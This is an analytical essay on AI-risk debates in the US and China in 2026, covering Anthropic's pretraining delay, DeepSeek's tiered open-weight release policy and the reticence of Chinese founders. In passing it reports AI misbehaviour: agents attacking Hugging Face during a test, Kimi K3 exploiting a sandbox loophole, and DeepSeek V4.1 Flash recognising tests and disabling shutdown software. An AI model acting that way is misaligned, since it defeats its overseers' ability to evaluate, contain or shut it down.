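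Huang accused the laboratories of asking for relief from existing laws. The request for antitrust waivers partly supports him, but the charge doesn't fit Amodei, at least on liability. In a second essay in November, Amodei wrote that complying with new AI legislation should not protect companies from being sued for harm, and that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. thezvi quotes both passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

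### What the companies have given up

The companies have made some real sacrifices for safety, which would not be expected if their warnings were only marketing. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little over two weeks before its limited release. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later estimated that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

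Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The refusal shows that Anthropic will quarrel with a powerful customer on principle, but it is weaker evidence that the company fears catastrophe, because the dispute was about how the military might use AI.

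Amodei described the most relevant sacrifice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei asked for a law requiring all frontier companies to wait before doing this, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.

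UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

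Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He expects the six-week delay to put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects the 14-day wait to matter more, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, but they are a reason not to measure a sacrifice by the length of the announced delay.

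The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the best case for continued suspicion. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, so nobody outside can confirm that it moved. In a filing of 26 October, before its shares began trading on 19 November, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay, although index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. The blogger concedes that the filing supports Anthropic on one point, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. The company therefore probably did delay something, but outsiders can't tell how much the delay cost.

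### Evidence from employees and former employees

People who leave a laboratory have less reason to advertise it. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic shortly before the September essay, and posts attributed to him said that AI developers believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei and his co-founders had also left a leading laboratory over its attitude to these risks, but then built a competitor. The 1,324 people who signed the July letter still worked in the industry and might gain from its success, but most had no company to promote in testimony.

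Such testimony makes it hard to believe that chief executives invented the fear to sell software. It's much less useful for judging whether the fear is justified, since colleagues can persuade each other of the same mistake. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence of danger because it had outside victims, though agents that attack other companies' computers are still far from unstoppable.

The suspicion remains strongest where the companies ask others to trust them. Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to resume pretraining, and which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Outside evaluators should be able to check such decisions, but thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model, are effective only because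 the government can impose serious penalties. By November Amodei was also saying that voluntary steps were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply.

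## Chinese companies after the American warnings of September 2026

The Chinese government dismissed some of the American warnings of September 2026 as "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026) explains in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing saw the calls for slower development as an attempt to hold China back. Still, in December DeepSeek published rules under which it might withhold a model from public download because people could lose control of it.

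### The official reply

According to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, Beijing accused Anthropic in particular of spreading alarm to push Chinese companies out of the AI race. Dario Amodei had made this accusation easy to make by also backing limits on chip exports to China. But Anthropic's motives don't settle whether the danger is real. Two days after Amodei's essay, the Chinese standards committee TC260 itself warned that AI had begun to speed up its own improvement.

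Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September, the day after Amodei's. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen did not mention human extinction. Chen was most worried about social stability, which he thought deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could ruin. His next concern was cyberthreats that would make it much easier to collect sensitive personal information. Neither is a catastrophic risk in itself, although Chen also wrote that month about threats to critical infrastructure, which could be one. A minister is unlikely to write and clear an essay in a day, so Chen's probably reflects his ministry's standing priorities more than its reaction to Amodei.

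Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that AI "must be kept under human control", and their September summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke doubts that the channel will achieve much, since it only helps after something has gone wrong, and notes that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the spy-balloon dispute of 2023. She would like companies and researchers in the two countries to exchange information directly, which would work only if Chinese companies were willing to discuss their own models' faults.

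### Eric Xu of Huawei

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", in remarks Thorbecke cites from Reuters. He also acknowledged a need for balance.

Xu suggested that Chinese models might still be at the stage of the 2023 models, which Amodei has argued were too weak to justify a pause. But Amodei wants developers to slow down once models show dangerous faults, while Xu thought Chinese developers might have to hurry until their models show such faults. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would gain from faster development, much as Nvidia would.

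There was already evidence against Xu's premise. The American firm Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a sandbox (a closed testing environment) during a cybersecurity test. Thorbecke adds that some Chinese AI agents have behaved deceptively. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many people in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If Qian is right, foreigners who search for the familiar English phrases could also miss what Chinese executives have said about the danger.

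Xu is a senior leader of Huawei, a very large company, but he is not its founder, and Huawei is not one of the nine companies that matter most here. In the remarks Thorbecke quotes, he named no particular harm and treated the risks as something other people were experiencing, so his comment does not count as a warning of catastrophe.

### Liu Shengyu and the fear of an American monopoly

Liu Shengyu, a machine-learning systems engineer at DeepSeek, was much angrier. In a Chinese blog post that NDTV reported in September, he wrote that Anthropic achieving artificial general intelligence first would be like Nazi Germany developing nuclear weapons before the Allies. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make frontier AI open and affordable enough, and suggested that leaving the most advanced systems to a few companies could have serious consequences.

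Liu evidently expects AI to become extremely powerful, and his fear is about who will own it. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that he too worried about power in very few hands. But the nuclear comparison fits badly with Liu's preference for open models. If artificial general intelligence really were like an atomic bomb, releasing it openly would give it to the next Hitler along with everyone else.

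Anthropic employees had a very different fear from Liu's at the time. NDTV reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive there, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Liu and Hubinger both work for AI companies but don't run them, so neither counts as a company leader.

### A paper with Liang Wenfeng's name on it

DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, came closer to a public statement by co-authoring a DeepSeek paper. In October, Thorbecke described it as a recent paper that bluntly warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

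That word is broad. An agent that falsely claims to have finished a job is untrustworthy, and so is one that copies itself to another company's server. Only the second brings people closer to losing control, and the word alone doesn't show which kind of fault the co-authors meant. Co-authorship also doesn't show who wrote the sentence, though a chief executive who disliked it could presumably have cut it.

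The paper carries some weight because Liang so rarely speaks in public, and it may be the closest thing to a speech that outsiders will get from him. It is still far from anything Amodei or Andrew Yao has said.

### How DeepSeek decides whether to release a model

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek's website had a much more specific document. Its Chinese title means "Summary of DeepSeek's Policy for Managing Systemic AI Risks", as IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports. DeepSeek wrote that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already be capable of causing systemic consequences. The document uses "systemic risk" as a general term for what others call frontier risk.

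DeepSeek's testing is probably not new. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company had run internal evaluations of such risks, but Chinese companies did not announce the details. The new policy is DeepSeek's first known public account of what it will do with the results.

DeepSeek starts by assessing a model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with the strongest existing open-weight model and with the most capable models in the world. It uses the comparison to place the model in one of three levels.

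| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek has to do | Whether it can publish the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary checks | Yes |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval | Yes, after a test without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers releasing the model in stages |
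| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis | Only if it can show and record a sufficient safety margin |

The level depends on a model's ability in each area, not on its overall rank. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that a model can trail the leaders in broad tests and still be alarmingly good at one task. According to the Russian business site Inc., reaching the frontier in a single dangerous area is enough to trigger the strictest rules.

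In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates how close a model comes to a limit the company has decided the model must not cross. It compares the risk that remains after its safeguards with that limit, and the gap between the two is the safety margin. At L3, DeepSeek must be able to show that the margin is large enough and must document this internally. At L2, Inc. reports, an internal ethics committee gives the approval.

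The test without guardrails deals with a problem specific to open-weight models. DeepSeek can filter requests made on its website and update those filters, but they don't come with a downloaded copy of the model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says the company must test any candidate for open release with such safeguards switched off, because other people could run it that way.

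If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin, it can postpone the release, offer a different version or limit some of the model's abilities. It can also sell access through its website or through its programming interface, which connects the model to other companies' software. DeepSeek judges those channels separately. It wrote in the document that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and on what conditions. It has not named any model it will withhold, and says it remains committed to open weights.

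### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek

The red lines are vague. DeepSeek says it based them mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an international discussion that is only beginning, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The company also admits that experts don't agree in every area. It calls the rules a precaution until the world has settled regulation and expects to revise them, as Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак* reports from the Wall Street Journal. DeepSeek is honest about these limits but gives outsiders little to check, and the company itself sets the red lines, measures how close it is to them and keeps the records.

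A bigger weakness is that the levels depend on what competitors have released. If a new DeepSeek model is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model, it is at L2, and DeepSeek has to analyse it against the red lines. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model a week later, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary checks, though it is as dangerous as before.

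This rule has a reasonable defence when the danger is a deliberate attack. An attacker will choose the best tool available, so releasing a slightly worse one adds little danger. The defence doesn't apply to loss of control. If two models could both escape human control, the weaker one is a separate hazard, and the existence of the stronger one doesn't reduce it. Even for cyberattacks, the rule lets the least careful developer of open models set the standard for everyone who follows the rule.

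DeepSeek's levels also govern release, although the company says it wants to manage risk throughout a model's life. A rule about publishing weights would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

The procedure also depends on evaluations that a capable model may recognise. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October and found that it often seemed to know it was being tested, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. In the same tests, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of trials after a shutdown warning, but in only 2 per cent when told to allow shutdown. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, DeepSeek could overestimate its safety margin.

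### Why DeepSeek published it

Keeping its best models off download sites might suit DeepSeek commercially. As Inc. points out, customers who now run its models on their own computers would have to pay to use DeepSeek's computers instead. But DeepSeek could lose companies that need to keep confidential data in-house, since they could switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. Openness was a large part of DeepSeek's appeal after it released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that allowed commercial use and modification.

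Actualno calls the policy a direct result of a change of attitude in China, where scientists and regulators had begun to discuss loss of control and autonomous cyberattacks. The site gives no evidence that anyone at DeepSeek was responding to the scientists, though the story is plausible and would be an important success for them. Three of the four risk areas overlap with the red lines that Chinese and foreign scientists signed in Beijing in 2024. All four also closely match those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and "systemic risk" is an EU term too, so DeepSeek may have been thinking of European regulators.

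The company may also have been preparing for Chinese rules. Chinese regulation had mostly covered public online services inside the country, so companies could largely decide for themselves whether to release weights on international platforms. In the summer of 2026, the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* described official signals that this would change. If tiered rules are coming, a company that already has three tiers of its own is well placed to influence them.

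Official encouragement still pointed the other way, toward open models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China crack down on open weight models* that people have predicted since January 2025 that companies would be forced to close their models, yet open releases have continued. Xi called for more open source in July. DeepSeek's promise to keep publishing weights where it safely can is consistent with both signals.

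### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Before DeepSeek published its policy, Alibaba and Tencent had already taken a narrower step by releasing advanced models with reduced ability to help with cyberattacks, according to Actualno. For an open-weight model, this makes more sense than a filter because the limitation is built into every downloaded copy, though someone with a copy could still try to train the skill back in.

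These measures address misuse by people. They show that Alibaba and Tencent now take AI-assisted attacks seriously enough to make a product worse in one respect, but they are not evidence that anyone at either company fears AI that nobody can stop. Cybersecurity was also one of Chen Yixin's main concerns, so neither company had to disagree with the government to act on it.

Moonshot has no known release policy like DeepSeek's. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. By the time the sandbox incident became known, anyone with enough computing power could already run a copy. A policy like DeepSeek's might have required Moonshot to test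 the model without guardrails before releasing the weights.

Chinese companies still rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years and found safety results for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31 models. Actualno cites the figure, which dates from October 2026. Many of the 857 are probably small variants of other models that wouldn't need a separate report, so the percentage may make the companies look worse than they are. Even allowing for those variants, the companies have released far more models than they have published safety results for.

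### Who spoke in person

DeepSeek has put loss of control in writing as a possible reason to withhold a model. Yet there is no known speech, interview or essay from these months in which Liang, or the founder of any other leading Chinese model company, explained that danger in his own words. Press reports on the policy quote the document and not Liang. A founder may still have spoken about it, since the foreign press focused mostly on DeepSeek's document and could easily have missed an interview in Chinese. The case does show that a Chinese company can adopt a rule about extreme risk without a founder becoming its public face. At Anthropic, Amodei announced the new commitments himself and argued for them at length.

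That autumn, Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, told Global Times that AI agents can cause harm at any point while they carry out a task, not only in their final answer. Training by trial and error rewards a model for finding strategies its developers never thought of. Dong said this inventiveness is a sign of ability in a game with fixed rules, but in the real world it can lead a model to cross limits people have set. He therefore wanted outside monitoring of models while they run, in addition to better training.

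Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, was careful not to single out DeepSeek, saying the assessment was meant to draw attention to problems common to large models. He also argued, correctly, that a growing industry needs more independent testers, though this argument also serves Fangcun's business. Like Tian Tian of RealAI, Li does not build frontier models, so his remarks are little evidence of what the heads of DeepSeek or Alibaba are willing to say.

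This interview appeared in Global Times, which had criticised Amodei's plan. A Chinese scientist could evidently discuss the control of AI in a state newspaper that autumn, as long as he presented it as an engineering problem for the whole industry. It is less clear how much the best-known professors said in public about the American warnings. Private talks with Americans, such as those that Xue Lan's institute joined before the summit, don't count as public statements.

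Dong also discussed AI that helps build the next generation of AI, the development that had alarmed Amodei most. If this becomes common, he said, supervisors may have to watch the development process as well as how people use the finished product. DeepSeek's three levels apply when a model is ready for release, which would be too late for supervising its development.

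## Why scientists speak and company leaders mostly do not

DeepSeek named loss of control in its December 2026 policy, so Chinese companies can evidently discuss the subject in public. It is less clear why their founders leave it to company documents. There are several explanations, most of which could be true together. The best way to test them is to look at the exceptions, especially Zhipu's two leaders, who signed warnings, and the scientists who used to work in industry.

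### Advising the state is part of a professor's job

Matt Sheehan argues that academics speak out more because they, not business leaders, advise the government and shape public debate. If he is right, we would expect people to start talking about catastrophic AI risk when they take an academic or advisory post, and founders who are also professors to talk about it more than other founders.

Two careers fit this well. Zhang Ya-Qin gave his warnings after leaving Baidu. Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and then led AI work at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. He says he has been thinking about artificial general intelligence since 2016, but his public engagement with safety is more recent, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* In July 2024 he made his debut as head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory and, Sheehan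 reports, used the occasion to argue for an urgent shift of research towards safety. His new post may not be the whole reason, since ChatGPT had meanwhile changed what people in the field talked about.

Tang Jie, a professor as well as a founder, also fits. Zhang Peng fits less well, because he signed two statements as Zhipu's chief executive. Founders can also advise the state. The premier asked Liang Wenfeng to comment on a draft of the Government Work Report, and companies helped write the safety frameworks. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said in *Chinese AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that technology and policy circles are "quite intertwined" in all of China's AI cities, while he sees a large gap between Silicon Valley and Washington.

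Sheehan's account therefore does more to explain why officials listen to professors than why professors speak in public, since someone who can brief the Politburo has less need to speak at conferences. Scientists may speak publicly partly because they are describing their own research. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that groups at top universities had produced much of China's technical work on frontier safety, while the leading companies had published relatively little. A computer science professor may be more likely than a chief executive to work closely with people who study deception in AI models, such as students.

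### What founders risk by speaking

Human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang gives a political explanation in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026). She attributes an "I know my place" mentality to Chinese technology founders, who have seen what happens to colleagues who look too independent.

Her most famous example is Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, who criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Within weeks, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the finance company he controlled. Over the following year they fined or investigated several of the largest internet groups. Wang describes Ma's absence from public view as a five-year disappearance. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, and eventually blocked the sale.

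If this explanation is right, Chinese founders should avoid grand claims of every kind, including hopeful ones, and they mostly do. Elon Musk says AI and robots could make work optional and money irrelevant, but when interviewers ask Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, why he builds humanoid robots, he always answers that it makes money. If founders were only protecting their sales, they would have reason to play down the dangers but not the benefits.

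However, Wang's examples are about financial regulation and a sale to a foreign buyer. No founder is known to have gotten into trouble for warning about catastrophic AI risk. Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, and the company went public less than three months later.

Professors can also be punished for speaking on the wrong subject. Lao Dongyan, who teaches law at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later a planned national identification system for internet users. After the later criticism, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Andrew Yao is at the same university, but he warned about machines that the state also wants to control, while Lao criticised the state's own use of technology.

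A better explanation than simple fear of punishment is therefore that founders gain nothing by alarming officials and cannot be sure where the limits are. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, gives another reason in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Lee writes that Chinese companies usually worry less about a future dangerous capability than about breaking a rule, especially one on politically sensitive content, because a violation could endanger their business. On this view, founders are too occupied with regulation to think much about extinction.

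In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Founders could then have repeated the phrase at almost no risk until the foreign ministry called American warnings "fearmongering" about two months later. No leading founder is known to have done so in a speech during that time. This suggests that political danger wasn't the only thing keeping them quiet, though it is a rough test, since two months is a short time and founders may have expected the mood to change.

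### Behind the frontier

Eric Xu of Huawei offered a nonpolitical reason when he said that Chinese developers can't yet feel the risks. In The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he linked this to the "massive computing power" of American companies. He said perhaps only the Americans know how advanced their models are.

Others hold similar views. Kyle Chan writes that Chinese companies expect a runaway takeoff to be far off because they have limited computing power and are progressing more slowly. Some engineers at China's top laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed a distant concern, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In the same article, Zilan Qian says that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things", and that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating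 how their work affects society.

Chinese researchers may also picture the arrival of very powerful AI differently from Americans. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes an essay in which Qian writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level intelligence to require interaction with the physical world. Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Someone who expects progress to depend on robots would expect to have more time to notice a problem. But opinion in China is divided. Thompson also mentions a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention.

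Distance from the frontier is a poor explanation for the silence of Chinese company leaders. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in May 2023. By September 2026, Chan was describing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot as nearly as powerful as the best American ones, which puts them well past anything the three men had when they signed. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China still trails on benchmarks of general ability, but by months. A lag of months would explain a short delay, but Chinese founders are still silent more than three years after the statement.

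People can also worry about dangerous models before any exist. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records. A year later, Huang Tiejun was writing about machines that might surpass people. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, when Zhipu's models were much less capable than they are today. All three reasoned about where the technology was going, and any founder who says he is building artificial general intelligence could do the same.

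Xu's explanation better accounts for differences in urgency. Amodei came to want developers to slow down only after he had seen AI speed up his own company's research and had read about the attack on Hugging Face. A Chinese founder without that experience might accept the danger in principle and still see no reason to speak publicly about it this year.

In Thompson's article, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says he thinks Chinese companies are more serious about general intelligence and self-improvement than most people believe, but see themselves as "fast followers". They expect the Americans to solve the hard problems of alignment and security first, and plan to use the results. This explains how a founder can be both ambitious and calm. The plan is risky for companies that publish their models' weights, because many American safeguards run on the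 developer's servers and would not protect a downloaded model.

### Open models and rapid adoption

The companies' business model may also discourage their leaders from speaking. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu attract users by letting them download models, and a founder who says that advanced AI might escape control also gives an argument against that practice. The government wants rapid adoption, so a warning could upset planners as well as customers. Lee writes that the government's "AI+" initiative aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

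American cases give this some support. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) describes Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as the strongest critics of existential-risk concerns at any major company. Meta was the American company best known for open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders warn the most, sell access to closed models.

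But openness can't be the main reason. Google keeps its best models closed, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the 2025 Paris summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Robin Li of Baidu said almost the same in 2023, when he called stagnation the greatest danger. Both men run large companies with many products, and Pichai sounds more like Li than like Hassabis, who works for him. Zhipu is also a counterexample, since it releases open-weight models and both of its leaders have signed warnings.

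Companies with open models can also benefit from discussing danger. They argue that security teams can inspect and adapt an open model for defence. According to CNA, Hugging Face used one such model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents. A founder could warn about attacks by AI agents while recommending his own product. It would be harder to promote a product while warning about extinction, so the business motive probably affects which dangers founders mention more than whether they mention any.

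### International circles

The scientists' foreign contacts are clearly one reason they speak out. The Carnegie Endowment describes the people behind CnAISDA as policy entrepreneurs whose efforts developed as they took part in a growing international conversation about frontier risk. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had long American careers, and Zhang Bo spent two years at the University of Illinois. Among people like Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, it isn't eccentric to say that AI could end humanity, and a Chinese professor who says so gains colleagues and invitations.

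The same explanation may work even better for the Americans. The host of The Cognitive Revolution says the leading developers in the San Francisco Bay Area have known each other for years and have read many of the same things, including the writers who first warned about AI. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk tells Thompson that science fiction deeply influenced the people building AI in the West. Amodei, Altman and Musk belonged to a community that argued about extinction before it had many products to sell. Zuckerberg and Pichai became powerful by other routes, and they talk about AI much as Robin Li does. So the outspoken American founders may be the exception that needs explaining, since executives don't usually warn that the technology they sell could kill everyone.

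Foreign experience alone doesn't lead people to speak publicly about AI risk, however. Zhou Bowen had spent years at IBM but was not a public voice on safety while he worked at JD.com. Chinese researchers also don't have to go abroad to encounter ideas about AI risk. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that they have read the science fiction and heard the predictions of doom, and that many younger ones follow the debate on foreign platforms.

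Personal invitations seem to matter more than exposure to the ideas. Political exposure, technical lag and the open-weight business can't easily explain why Zhipu's leaders signed and those of DeepSeek and Moonshot did not, because all three companies work under the same government, have been behind the Americans and release open-weight models. Zhipu differs in that it grew out of Tsinghua, where the organisers of IDAIS work. This is only one company, and Zhu Yibo of StepFun signed without an obvious tie of this kind, but personal ties still seem to explain the pattern better than the other factors do.

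### People the state trusts

Another possible reason is that the state prefers to discuss risk through people it trusts. In Wang's account, Chinese founders understand that the state decides what AI is for and what limits apply to it. She quotes the technology analyst Afra Wang, who says of AI in China that "the instrument does not get to interpret itself".

The conference programmes seem to fit such a division of labour. At the Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot talked about efficiency to a large official audience. At official events in Shanghai, Yao and Zheng Nanning talked about elimination and loss of control. Nobody has shown that organisers assigned these subjects, and each man may have talked about what interested him.

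The state does not seem to have prompted these scientists to speak, but it may have chosen some of them as spokesmen later, when it needed experts whom foreigners already respected. If it had only wanted trusted spokesmen, it would have kept them closer to its policy. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which Beijing has never supported, and Zeng Yi wants to slow AI development. Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their co-authors wrote about catastrophe in 2021, when there was little sign that the leadership was interested.

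### What the company documents change

DeepSeek's policy is the strongest evidence against the claim that Chinese companies can't feel the danger. The company treats systemic consequences as already possible, and it has rules for models at the global frontier, which it wouldn't need if it expected to trail forever. But the policy is consistent with part of Xu's reasoning, because its rules are lightest for models that trail the best open-weight ones. DeepSeek still treats danger as coming mostly from frontier models.

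The policy also weakens the claim that a company that depends on open releases can't admit they might be dangerous. DeepSeek admitted this and stayed committed to open weights. Alibaba and Tencent made their models somewhat less capable in order to make cyberattacks harder. These companies appear willing to accept some commercial cost, at least when the danger is specific and the remedy is technical.

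The evidence that political exposure keeps company leaders quiet is mixed. DeepSeek published the words "loss of control", which its founder, Liang, would probably not have allowed if he thought them dangerous. But it did so after Xi had used the phrase and the standards committee had published its third framework, as a cautious company would. The document, posted on a website, also exposed nobody in particular, since Liang did not have to answer questions about it or say how likely he thinks a disaster is.

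Companies were using this approach long before December. Singer hoped that promises like the Chinese safety pledge of December 2024 could become an informal path to international rules. Liang's company now has a position, but he has not given a speech about it. The reverse happened at xAI in the United States. Musk made speeches without a company position behind him and had put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20 per cent, but in mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute found that xAI shared no information about extreme risks.

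The documents contain less about the professors. DeepSeek based its red lines partly on an international discussion that is still in its early stages, in which Chinese scientists have been among the more active participants. Their network's ideas may therefore have reached DeepSeek's founder, who never joined it. But the scientists' roles as advisers and the state's trust in them have not changed.

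### Do the scientists mean it?

The explanations that best fit the scientists also give reasons to doubt their sincerity. If a professor gains official favour and foreign friends by warning about AI, he might do so without much conviction. In an essay for Tsinghua CISS, the university's security centre, Dong extends this suspicion to experts in general. Dong argues that computer scientists warn of technical catastrophe, philosophers point to moral hazards and economists predict upheaval in the labour market, and that each profession thereby makes itself seem needed.

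Karson Elmgren, who wrote *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* and co-wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, has a good reply to the charge that the warnings are meant for foreigners. Most of his sources are in Chinese, and many were meant only for Chinese audiences. He adds that even if the statements were intended to fool foreigners, they would mainly have influenced opinion inside China, because Chinese people with a moderate interest in AI will have heard few more authoritative views on what it could do to society.

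The reply is strongest for Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, but they also need it least. Elmgren chose to write about them partly because Western media had given them less coverage. The suspicion is more natural for the four who appear most often beside foreigners. Two of them can be defended in the same way: Zhang Ya-Qin listed his fears in a Chinese-language journal, and Zeng gave his to a commentator from People's Daily. Yao made his starkest remark to a mixed audience of Chinese and foreign guests. Xue Lan has said too little about catastrophe in his own words to offer much of a test.

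Experts who speak to a Chinese audience could still be seeking status. Elmgren accepts that some may be, and most suspects those who became interested recently and have done little substantial work.

Huang meets that standard better on duration than on substance. He has written about superhuman machines since 2015 and has kept his forecast for general intelligence at around 2045, but the academy he chairs has produced little safety research. Zhou came to the subject late but supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China. However, Elmgren finds that the training of SafeWork-R1, the main example of Zhou's plan to build safety in from the start, doesn't obviously differ from that of a typical frontier model. Zheng Nanning is easier to doubt because he had not discussed the subject in public before 2025, when he gave it a single slide. Still, the Politburo's choice of him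 as a speaker suggests he had little need for more status.

Elmgren's evidence can't rule out money as another motive. Officials who fund research also listen to Chinese speeches, and a scientist who says that safety lags behind capability is often asking for a bigger budget. The statement can still be true, just as doctors who want more money for vaccines are usually right about the disease.

The remaining doubt is more about the quality of the scientists' views than their honesty. Elmgren thinks these views have not had to survive much hard argument, and the 2021 paper by Gao, Huang and their co-authors is an example. They recommend an approach that would help AI develop "consciousness similar to that of human beings", but elsewhere treat consciousness as a source of the danger that a machine will evade human control. They probably used the word in two senses without noticing. People who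 were only pretending to be concerned might have written something more consistent, but an official looking for a policy would not get much help from the paper.

### Whose warnings bind the companies

A Chinese scientist can be sincere and still have no power over the people who train the models. Lee says the community concerned with frontier risk has far less institutional authority than two groups of agencies. The first group, the state security ministry and the internet regulator, mainly wants control over information and social order. The second group, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, mainly wants speed. Lee admits this division is rough, since the industry ministry also helped issue the rules on labelling AI content.

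Companies have to listen to officials such as Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In a September 2026 essay, Chen listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and better monitoring, but not for slower development. A developer reading the essay would learn to test for political security risks before self-replication.

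The state can also stop a product. According to CNA, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the internet regulator finished its rules on generative AI. They released many of them after the rules took effect in August. No Chinese scientist's warning is known to have delayed a release. Scientists who want a release delayed must persuade the regulator, and their best current opportunity is the planned mandatory standard for AI agents.

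In the United States, the person who gives a warning can also have the power to act on it. Amodei said that AI was moving too fast and then postponed his own company's next model, though his decision bound nobody else and he could reverse it. A Chinese professor who calls for restraint needs somebody else to agree before even one company holds back.

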